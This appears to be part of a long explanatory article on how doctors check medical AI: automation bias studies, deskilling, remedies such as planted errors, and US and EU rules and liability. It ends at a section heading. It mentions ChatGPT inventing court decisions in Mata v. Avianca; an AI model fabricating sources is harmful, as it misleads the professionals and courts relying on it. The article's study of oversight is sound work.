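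Written cases also leave out the work a doctor does to gather the information in them. In a real clinic, a patient may forget to mention a drug, and a doctor who asks about it can prevent an error that no study with written cases would measure. LLMs may have a further advantage with written cases because their training data include many texts in the same format.

Scoring can also favour AI. A blogger who writes as allenlimd criticises a widely quoted comparison on treatment cases, in which AI scored 89% and physicians 34%, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*. Graders awarded points for up to 22 items and deducted none for wrong or unnecessary tests, so a long list scored better than a short, well-chosen one. This objection applies less to the diagnosis trial by Goh and colleagues, who allowed only three diagnoses and three next steps per case.

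In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji says hospitals learned from decades of attempts to improve health care that doing better on measurable steps, such as following a guideline, does not always make patients healthier. He cites the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, where the notes improved but treatment failure did not clearly change. Before AI replaces doctors or teams of doctors and AI, Ranji wants comparisons in real clinics that measure patients' health, experience and safety. The insulin trial shows that such studies are possible for a narrow task with a measurable goal.

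### Combining answers without giving anyone the last word

A doctor who makes more mistakes than an AI can still improve its results if her mistakes are different. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 2,100 written cases and over 40,000 diagnoses by medical professionals and five LLMs. The researchers combined the diagnoses into simulated groups of people, LLMs, or both. A group of LLMs outperformed 85% of individual people. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only people or only LLMs, and those with several of each did best. When the LLMs failed, a person often knew the right answer.

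In these groups, each member answered separately and a fixed rule combined the results, so nobody reviewed the AI's answer or could overrule it. To see how this can improve accuracy, suppose an AI is right in 90% of cases, two doctors are each right in 80%, and their errors are independent. The clinic follows the AI unless both doctors agree on a different diagnosis. In 1,000 cases, the AI is wrong in 100, and both doctors are right in 64 of those. The AI is right in the other 900, and both doctors are wrong in 36 of those. Even if the doctors agree on the same wrong diagnosis in all 36, the vote corrects 64 errors and adds 36, raising accuracy from 90% to 92.8%. When there are many possible diagnoses, two mistaken doctors will rarely name the same one, so the vote adds fewer errors. This may be why the mixed groups had their greatest advantage on open-ended questions.

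The gain shrinks if the doctors and the AI find the same cases difficult, and it disappears if the doctors copy the AI. Using two doctors also takes both doctors' time for every case, unless the clinic asks the second only when the first disagrees with the AI. The result is the same either way, because the AI's answer can change only if both doctors reject it. With the figures above, the clinic would need the second doctor for at most 280 of the 1,000 cases.

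## Why do human checks on AI fail, and what makes them work better?

A doctor's review improves an AI's decisions only if she corrects enough of its errors and leaves most of its right answers alone. She can fail because she trusts the AI too much or too little, barely looks at its work, or no longer has the skill to judge it. A hospital needs to know which of these is happening, because a warning that makes an over-trusting doctor more careful could lead a sceptical one to reject even more good advice.

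### Following wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues measured it in 2023 in an experiment that Sánchez describes. Twenty-seven radiologists each read 50 mammograms and gave each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. They also saw a suggested category for each image, which they believed came from a new AI product but which the researchers had chosen. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

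| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists were usually wrong when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Part of the difference in accuracy between cases with right and wrong suggestions may come from right suggestions raising accuracy, rather than wrong ones lowering it. An AI that is wrong in 30% of cases would also be far worse than the systems clinics use, and no patient depended on the answers. The experiment therefore shows that wrong advice can mislead experts, but not how often it does so at work.

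Experience protected readers more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, which tested nine readers on 20 brain scans. On scans where the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers gave the lowest rating of suspicion in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

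AI can also mislead readers by failing to mark a cancer. Sánchez cites an eye-tracking study in which ten NHS breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI. For cancers the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The test set contained unusually many AI errors, so these figures are an early warning rather than an estimate for real screening.

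Doctors also follow wrong advice from LLMs. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. Forty-four physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course on using and criticising LLMs, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

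Physicians who received error-free AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. Both groups had access to AI, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice.

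Some of this may be ordinary deference to an apparent expert. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or from a human specialist. If so, labeling advice as AI-written will not be enough to make doctors question it.

### Approving drafts without catching the errors

A doctor who reviews many drafts in a row may not read them closely enough to notice errors. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested this in a simulation by asking 20 primary care physicians to edit and "send" AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one misspelled a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination, a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the last treated a child's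 diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI-generated drafts, four of which contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one dealt with all four. Each error was missed by at least 13 of them. Yet 90% of the physicians considered the drafts trustworthy, and 75% considered them safe to use.

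At least 20% of these physicians edited each faulty draft but left the error in, since at least 65% missed each error and only 35% to 45% sent the drafts unedited. Perhaps those who made edits were improving the wording. To catch the blood clot or the ketoacidosis, a physician had to go back to the patient's message and notice what the reply left out, which is harder than spotting a false statement. The study had no group of physicians who wrote their own replies, so we can't tell how many would have missed the same signs without a draft.

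Careful checking can use up the time that a draft was supposed to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study by Dartmouth researchers that compared AI drafts with real replies, using 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers concluded that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than writing the reply themselves. When that happens, a doctor with a full inbox can save time only by checking the draft less carefully.

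Even a qualified person who must sign a document may not check it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger sued an airline in a New York federal court. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for legal research, and it invented several court decisions. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing that cited the decisions, without looking them up. The airline's lawyers could not find them, and in June 2023 the judge fined the two men and their firm $5,000. Courts have since dealt with many similar filings.

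LoDuca had the training, the professional duty and an easy way to check the citations. But he relied on Schwartz, who had relied on ChatGPT, so LoDuca signed without checking them himself. The same could happen in a clinic if a doctor signs an AI's draft because a nurse has already seen it, while the nurse assumes that the doctor will read it. In a lawsuit, the other side has a strong reason to look up citations, but in a clinic nobody has a similar reason to reread a message about a child's stomach bug until the child gets worse.

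### Rejecting good advice

Doctors can also trust an AI too little. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses on average, but the AI's predictions did not, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists.

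Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists made two mistakes in combining the evidence. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, and they treated the two as independent, although both came from the same image. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that multiplies the odds by four, which raises the probability to 31%. The AI's prediction, taken alone, would multiply the odds by six. If she treats it as independent, she multiplies by both numbers and reaches 73%. But if the AI's prediction is based mostly on the same shadow, it might only double the odds she already had. The correct probability would then be 47%, which is higher than if she ignored the AI and lower than if she counted the shadow twice.

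Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, hospitals should usually give a case to either the AI or a radiologist, and rarely to a radiologist using AI. This is an argument for deferral, discussed earlier.

Clinicians' attitudes also affect whether they accept AI advice. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, reviewed 45 studies and found that clinicians who started with a negative view of AI were less likely to agree with its recommendations. They accepted advice more often when told that it came from a person. Jackson and colleagues also cite AI systems in real use that made no difference to patients because clinicians rejected recommendations that conflicted with their first judgement.

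Ignoring an AI can be reasonable. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had tested it independently. When researchers tested it across 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and about 88% of its alerts were false, according to Sánchez. A doctor who had learned to distrust these alerts was being rational, but she may reject good advice if she carries that distrust over to a better system.

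Low use of a tool is therefore weak evidence that doctors are rejecting good advice. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals in New York used AI drafts for patient messages at an overall rate of 19.4%. But the software wrote a draft for every message, and 80% of the messages received no reply. Usage rose from 12% to 20% when the health system improved the instructions to the AI, which suggests some of the early drafts were not worth using.

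### Losing the skill to check

The best-known evidence that relying on AI may weaken the skills doctors need to check it comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and in the three months after.

Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of those 648 patients, 39 more than they did. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding at least one were 0.69 times what they had been before AI (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

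This doesn't prove that AI caused the decline. The study had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, and the patients, the season or the doctors' workload may have changed between the two periods. As Sánchez notes, the study also can't show whether any loss of skill lasted, or whether the doctors had lost an ability or just their habit of searching carefully.

A later trial in Norway found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

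| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment, neither group's results without AI had changed significantly. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times as high after AI as before it (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). That interval overlaps with the Polish study's, so both studies are compatible with a modest loss of skill.

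The Norwegian trial might have missed a loss for two other reasons. The software did not help the experienced doctors find more polyps, so they may never have come to depend on it. The trial also didn't count polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. In an earlier colonoscopy trial that Sánchez describes, much of AI's benefit came from adenomas of 5 millimetres or less, and a doctor who had stopped searching carefully would probably miss small growths first.

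The effect may also depend on when doctors start using AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors. A hospital could monitor the effect by having doctors do some procedures without AI each month and tracking how much they find.

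### Why better AI is harder to check

Suppose a doctor approves 50 drafts a day. If 4% of them contain an error, she gets two faulty drafts a day, which keeps her in practice at finding errors. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, she gets one about every 20 working days, after approving nearly a thousand good drafts. By then she has little reason to expect an error and little recent practice at finding one. The remaining errors may also be subtler, since developers tend to fix the obvious ones first. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians in their study may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine, even though four in 18 contained errors.

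In 2005, the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner measured how expectations affect a search by asking volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on baggage screening. When half of the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%.

More accurate AI is still better for patients, even if it makes doctors less alert. Suppose an AI's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, and the doctor catches 30% of its errors instead of 60%. In 10,000 cases, the number of AI errors that reach patients falls from 200 to 70. But the number she catches falls from 300 to 30, and she will still overturn some right answers by mistake, as the formula in the previous section showed. A hospital that measured her performance with the old system would greatly overestimate how much protection she provides with the new one.

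### Should the doctor decide before she sees the AI's answer?

One remedy for automation bias is for the doctor to record her own judgement before she sees the AI's. She then has to examine the case herself, and any disagreement with the AI is easy to see.

The evidence on accuracy mostly favours showing clinicians the AI's output before they form their own judgement. The review of 52 clinical studies in the previous section found larger gains when clinicians saw the case and the AI's output together. Jackson and colleagues found one study that compared the two orders, and clinicians did better when they saw the AI's recommendation first. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the order made little difference overall, but physicians who saw the AI's analysis first chose better diagnoses and next steps.

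These findings don't rule out the remedy, because average accuracy mainly reflects cases where the AI is right. The invented figures below show how the same doctor might perform under each arrangement.

| | Sees the AI's answer with the case | Records her own judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI is right | 95% | 88% |
| Correct when the AI is wrong | 20% | 50% |
| Overall, if the AI is right in 90% of cases | 87.5% | 84.2% |
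| Overall, if the AI is right in 70% of cases | 72.5% | 76.6% |

With these figures, showing the doctor the AI's answer immediately gives better average results if the AI is right in more than about 81% of cases, even though the doctor catches far fewer of its errors. If those errors are especially dangerous, a clinic may reasonably accept a slightly lower average to catch more of them. To decide when to show the AI's answer, the clinic needs separate results for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong.

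Doctors who record their own judgement before seeing the AI's may still abandon it. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians first answered alone, but many gave up a correct answer when a citation seemed to support the AI's wrong one.

Recording a doctor's first judgement also shows what the doctor changed after seeing the AI's answer. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* describes trainee radiologists who could revise their ratings after seeing an AI's and had to give a reason. They sometimes changed a BI-RADS category because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI, so they had become surer without necessarily seeing anything new in the image.

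A clinic can vary whether doctors see the AI's answer before or after making their own judgement. It could show the answer immediately in most cases and ask for an independent judgement first in a random sample, to learn how often doctors are right when the AI is wrong. It could also ask for an independent judgement first whenever a mistake would be irreversible.

### Planted test errors

To keep airport screeners alert when real weapons are rare, software inserts images of weapons into the X-rays of ordinary bags and tells the screeners afterwards whether they noticed. A clinic could do the same for doctors by adding faulty drafts to their queues and blocking those drafts from reaching patients.

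Suppose a clinic produces 1,000 drafts a week and two contain real errors. Planting 20 more errors raises the share of faulty drafts from 0.2% to about 2.2%, which gives doctors more reason to expect errors and more practice at finding them. The clinic also learns how many of the planted errors doctors miss, while it can't count real errors that nobody noticed.

Support for planting errors in AI drafts comes mainly from laboratory research. Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards. It is less certain that planted errors would help a doctor who reads AI drafts for months. They would have to resemble the AI's real errors, including omissions, or doctors would learn to look for the wrong things, such as misspelled drug names. Planted errors also take up doctors' time and might make some doctors reject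 good drafts.

### Showing how uncertain the AI is

Doctors could check more efficiently if they knew which answers were most likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of this idea. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI worked through six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also learned how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test and saw a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. The rating was the average of scores from three LLMs of different families.

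Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is among the most direct evidence for any of these remedies, but the conditions were favourable. The other LLMs had to spot errors that the researchers had planted, which may be easier than catching a mistake that several LLMs would make themselves. Half of the recommendations were wrong, so a warning was much more useful than it would be if one in a hundred were wrong. The physicians received both cues together, so the trial can't show which of them helped.

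Showing clinicians how certain an AI is can backfire. Jackson and colleagues describe a study in which this information improved clinicians' diagnoses overall but made them worse when the AI was highly certain, possibly because the clinicians stopped checking. When the AI is wrong, showing that it is highly certain could be more dangerous than not showing its certainty at all.

### Limits on workload, and training

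A doctor can't check a draft properly in ten seconds. In one study that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, time pressure made clinicians less accurate when they worked alone but not when they had an AI, because they relied on its advice. Relying on the advice helps if it is right, but it also means that a hospital could give doctors less time per case, see no fall in average accuracy and fail to notice that they had largely stopped checking.

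US federal rules already limit similar work. A laboratory technician may examine no more than 100 cervical smear slides in 24 hours, and laboratories must set each person's own limit within that maximum according to performance. A clinic could set a limit for AI drafts by varying the number doctors review per hour and counting how many planted errors they miss at each pace. Without such a test, any number is a guess. A limit also reduces the time the AI saves, so managers will be tempted to raise it.

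General training seems to offer little protection. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had taken a course, but wrong advice still misled them. They might have done even worse without the course, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison. But Jackson and colleagues found no study in which knowing more about AI improved clinicians' decisions, and in one study it made them worse.

A more promising approach is to have doctors practice on real cases from the AI they will use and then see the right answers. This would show them where that system fails, and the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues suggests that people work better with AI when they receive feedback. Biro's simulation could serve as such an exercise if the physicians learned at the end which four drafts were wrong.

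## What do regulators and the law require of the human?

A hospital can decide how its doctors check an AI's work, within limits set by law. The law also affects who pays when a check fails. In the United States, software can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if doctors can review its recommendations.

### Four criteria in American law

The FDA treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Congress exempted some decision support from this rule in 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Software qualifies only if it meets all four criteria:

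1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a test result in the patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives her recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Its maker intends her to be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software when she decides about a patient.

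Software that analyzes mammograms or chest X-rays fails the first criterion, so it is a device however well it explains its output. Most LLM tools that analyze the text of a medical record can meet the first two criteria, and whether they are devices then depends on the professional's role.

The FDA (2026) recommends that developers meet the independent-review criterion by explaining in plain language what data the software uses, how they built and tested it, and on which patients. It also recommends that the output show the relevant facts about the patient and flag missing, corrupted or unexpected values. In the metformin example, a warning about the mistyped kidney value would give the doctor a reason to open the laboratory report.

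One of the agency's examples fails this test even though a professional has plenty of time to make the decision. The software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, based on the radiologist's written report and the patient's record. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. But the doctor can't see which facts the software took from the record, which of those facts most influenced its suggestion, or whether the training cases resemble her own patients. The FDA would therefore regulate the software as a device.

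The criterion covers what the software allows a doctor to do, but doesn't require her to do it. A developer could provide every source and still sell the product to a clinic where doctors accept its advice without reading them. The FDA says some developers may need usability tests to show that their design meets the criterion, but the exemption doesn't require a trial of how many errors doctors catch. Earlier experiments with heat maps and citations suggest that the results of such a trial would often be disappointing.

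### What changed in January 2026

The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and made a minor correction on 29 January. The guidance describes the agency's current thinking and, unlike the four criteria, is not binding.

The main change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. Under the 2022 guidance, developers had to offer a list of options to qualify for the exemption, even when only one made medical sense. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, a program may recommend a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics. The law firm Covington points out that the FDA has not changed its interpretation of the statute, so the rule still stands and the agency is choosing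 not to enforce it. The FDA hasn't explained how a developer should establish that only one option is appropriate.

The FDA still regulates software for time-critical decisions, but its reasoning has changed. It used to rely on the criterion about recommendations. Its main reason now is that a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from her weight, blood pressure, smoking and a blood test can therefore go unregulated in practice, but the same software is a regulated device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours.

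*Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, from another law firm, Cooley, notes that this remains controversial because doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work. Cooley also objects that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 paper from an aerospace institute. The citation is weak, but the newer experiments in the previous section support the concern. A more practical problem is that the FDA doesn't say exactly when a decision becomes time-critical.

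Here is how the rules apply to three familiar kinds of software.

| Software | Is it a device? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warning to a doctor that two drugs interact | No, if she can review the basis of the warning | It matches the patient's drugs against accepted sources, such as approved drug labels |
| Alarm that a hospital patient may have sepsis | Yes | It gives a specific diagnostic output and supports an urgent decision |
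| Chatbot that tells patients what their symptoms mean and what to do | Yes, if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment | The user is not a health care professional |

The chatbot is the hardest to classify in practice. The FDA says software that gives patients recommendations about disease does not qualify for the exemption. But it has chosen not to enforce the device rules for some low-risk software, and its 2026 guidance doesn't specify which health chatbots or symptom checkers this covers. Classification also depends on the maker's intent. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, it said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment, although people ask it about both. Covington lists other gaps, including chatbots for clinicians and prescription renewals written by AI, such as the lisinopril renewal.

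In the Los Angeles Times, Zikry argues that the most autonomous clinical AI is the least regulated. The law is meant to regulate such AI more strictly, since software that bypasses the doctor loses the exemption. But his complaint fairly describes what happens while the FDA leaves its policy on patient chatbots unclear.

The FDA has begun to consider an alternative. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which changes no rules, and invited comments until 19 October. The agency suggests rating a system's risk on two scales, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). One scale runs from giving information to acting autonomously, and the other measures how much harm a wrong output could do. Software for patients might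 need stronger controls because patients are less able to recognise errors. The FDA also raises the possibility of assessing an AI's competence somewhat as medical schools and hospitals assess doctors, with standard tests followed by confirmation in clinical use.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act does not release software from regulation because a doctor can check it. For AI systems that it classes as high-risk, Article 14 makes human oversight an additional duty. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

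- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of the risk of automation bias, which the Act names explicitly;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it safely to a halt.

Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital would find it hard to meet this duty by choosing a junior employee who can see an alarm but is not allowed to overrule it.

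Article 14 does not generally require an expert in the loop. It normally requires two people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it, but only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. An AI that renewed prescriptions within fixed limits (A3 on the clinical gradient) could in principle comply if a competent person monitored it and could stop it. Other laws, such as national rules on who may prescribe, might still forbid this.

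An AI medical device is high-risk under the EU AI Act if European device law requires an independent body to assess it before sale. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs this assessment. The Act also lists systems for triaging emergency patients as high-risk. Neither group normally includes programs that only book appointments or general chatbots whose makers do not intend them for medical use.

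None of these duties applies yet. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, including emergency triage, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed changing how the Act applies to medical devices, so that requirements such as Article 14 would apply to them only through device law.

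Developers can use the delay to test whether their oversight measures work. Testing is particularly important for measures meant to meet the duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias. Even trained physicians followed wrong advice in the Pakistani trial, so a warning in the instructions is unlikely to be enough.

### State laws on therapy, insurance and licensing

American states license doctors and therapists, and several have used that power to limit AI. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. The laws differ more than the word "ban" suggests. An Illinois law of August 2025 allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for administrative work and record-keeping, but it may not make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients. Tennessee only prohibits presenting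 an AI as a therapist, according to National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy*. Utah permits mental health chatbots that disclose that they are AI.

Colorado regulates therapists' own use of AI in more detail. As National Law Review's *Colorado Joins Other State AI Leaders in Regulating the Use of AI* explains, therapists must review all AI output and approve any AI-written treatment plan. An AI may take part in therapeutic communication with a client only if the therapist takes part at the same time.

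California's governor vetoed a similar bill, SB 903, on 30 September 2026. Supporters had argued it would keep clinicians involved in care. Opponents said it would make clinicians constantly review and sign off on AI activity, even when routine. The governor called the bill too broad and invited a narrower one. Both sides had a point, since a required signature can stop an error only if the therapist has time to read the material before signing.

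On the same day, the governor signed AB 1979, which applies to medical practices, clinics and hospitals from January 2027. According to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026), it requires health care providers to take reasonable steps to preserve a clinician's independent judgement when AI informs care, and bars them from using AI to perform independently any clinical function legally reserved for licensed people. A Californian clinic that let an AI renew lisinopril without a clinician's approval would probably break this law, while Utah has waived its usual rules for a trial of AI prescribing.

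Insurance laws also protect patients when a health insurer refuses to pay for treatment it considers medically unnecessary. Software can produce such refusals very quickly. Since January 2025, California's SB 1120 has required a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to make any decision to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. An AI may still help process the request. Several other states have similar laws.

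A doctor's signature on a decision may not mean that the doctor reviewed the patient's record. In 2023, before SB 1120 became law, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of a computer program, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If the figure is right, a doctor formally made each decision but could not have read the patient's record in that time. SB 1120 requires insurers to consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, so regulators can check for that as well as for a signature.

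New York's legislature considered treating an AI's advice as unlicensed practice. The original version of Senate bill S7263 would have barred chatbots from giving any "substantive response, information, or advice" that only a licensed professional may give, according to Dechert's *Artificial Advice, Real Liability* (2026). The bill would also have let people harmed by a chatbot sue its operator. In *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (2026), the bill's sponsor argued that a person who poses as a doctor and gives harmful advice is criminally liable, and that chatbots should face the same standard. Zikry objected that the bill might make even basic medical guidance from an AI illegal.

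An amendment in May 2026 addressed much of that objection. As amended, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) would prohibit an operator from knowingly letting its chatbot impersonate a licensed professional. The operator would still be liable even if it told users that they were talking to a machine. A chatbot that explained the risks of high potassium without posing as a doctor would apparently be legal. The amended bill also drops patients' right to sue and leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general, who could seek up to $15,000 a day.

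The bill has not become law. The Senate sent it back to its Rules Committee on 5 June, as LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) records, and Newsday (2026) reported that lawmakers had adjourned for the rest of the year. But states may not need a new law to act against chatbots. In May 2026, Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine filed a complaint that Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) describes as the first action of its kind by a state medical board.

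### The American Medical Association's position

The American Medical Association (AMA) wants physicians to keep the central role. In August 2026 it published a framework with the Digital Medicine Society, separate from its October advice on clinical agents. According to Axios, the framework states that AI will change individual tasks but that a physician's lasting responsibilities, including human connection, clinical judgement and responsible use of technology, will stay much the same. The AMA's chief executive, Whyte, told Axios that performing a diagnostic test is not in itself the practice of medicine.

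That distinction partly rebuts the case for autonomous AI, since most of the studies supporting it measure diagnosis or the choice of treatment. But it doesn't show that a physician must approve every diagnosis. A clinic could preserve human connection without involving an expert in every decision by letting an AI decide routine cases and giving its doctors more time to talk to patients.

The AMA also has an interest in the outcome because it represents physicians, whose income and authority depend partly on which tasks the law reserves for them. This doesn't make its argument wrong, and some of its opponents have commercial interests too. But lawmakers should ask the AMA for the same evidence they would ask a developer for, such as how many harmful errors physician review prevents and how many it adds.

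### Who answers for a mistake?

Few court decisions deal directly with medical AI, so lawyers mostly reason from ordinary malpractice law. A patient who sues a doctor in the United States must generally prove that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused harm. The standard is roughly what a reasonably competent doctor would have done in the same situation. An AI's advice is part of that situation, but following it is not in itself a defence.

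| | Doctor follows the advice | Doctor rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice was wrong | She may be liable if a competent doctor would have noticed the error | The advice causes no harm, so there is normally no claim |
| Advice was right | The patient gets the right care, so there is normally no claim | She may be liable if a competent doctor would have acted on it |

If the doctor signs the lisinopril renewal without looking at the potassium result, she will struggle to blame the AI that drafted it, because the result was in the record. If the AI warned her about the potassium and she dismissed the warning, the patient's lawyer could show the jury a log of both.

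The law can also discourage a doctor from following good advice. Suppose an AI correctly recommends an unusually high dose for one patient. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) pointed out in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* that a doctor who rejects this advice and gives the usual dose is generally safe from liability, even if the patient does worse. If she follows similar advice and it turns out to be wrong, she may be liable for departing from the standard of care. Her legally safest course is to use AI only to confirm what she would have done anyway, which removes much of its benefit. This could change as AI becomes part of normal practice, because a competent doctor would then be expected to take its advice seriously.

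Jurors may already expect this. In an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Bernstein and colleagues asked members of the public to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient when an AI had detected the bleed, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too. The participants were not real jurors, but a radiologist who knows of such results might order extra scans whenever an AI marks something, just to protect herself.

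A patient may be able to sue the hospital and the software's developer as well as the doctor. A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence, and patients could also argue that it chose the software carelessly or gave its doctors too little time to check it. Patients can sue the developer over a defective product, but American courts have not settled when software counts as a product. Developers may also argue that they only had to warn the doctor, who was then responsible for protecting the patient. Courts have long accepted this argument from drug companies. A doctor in the loop can therefore reduce the developer's legal risk as well as the patient's medical risk.

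European law is moving some responsibility back to developers. A new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software, including AI. An injured patient will have to prove a defect, the harm and the link between them, but not that the developer was careless. Zikry proposes adapting US malpractice law to AI. Axios reported in August 2026 that liability for an AI's errors remained largely unaddressed.

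### The human as a "moral crumple zone"

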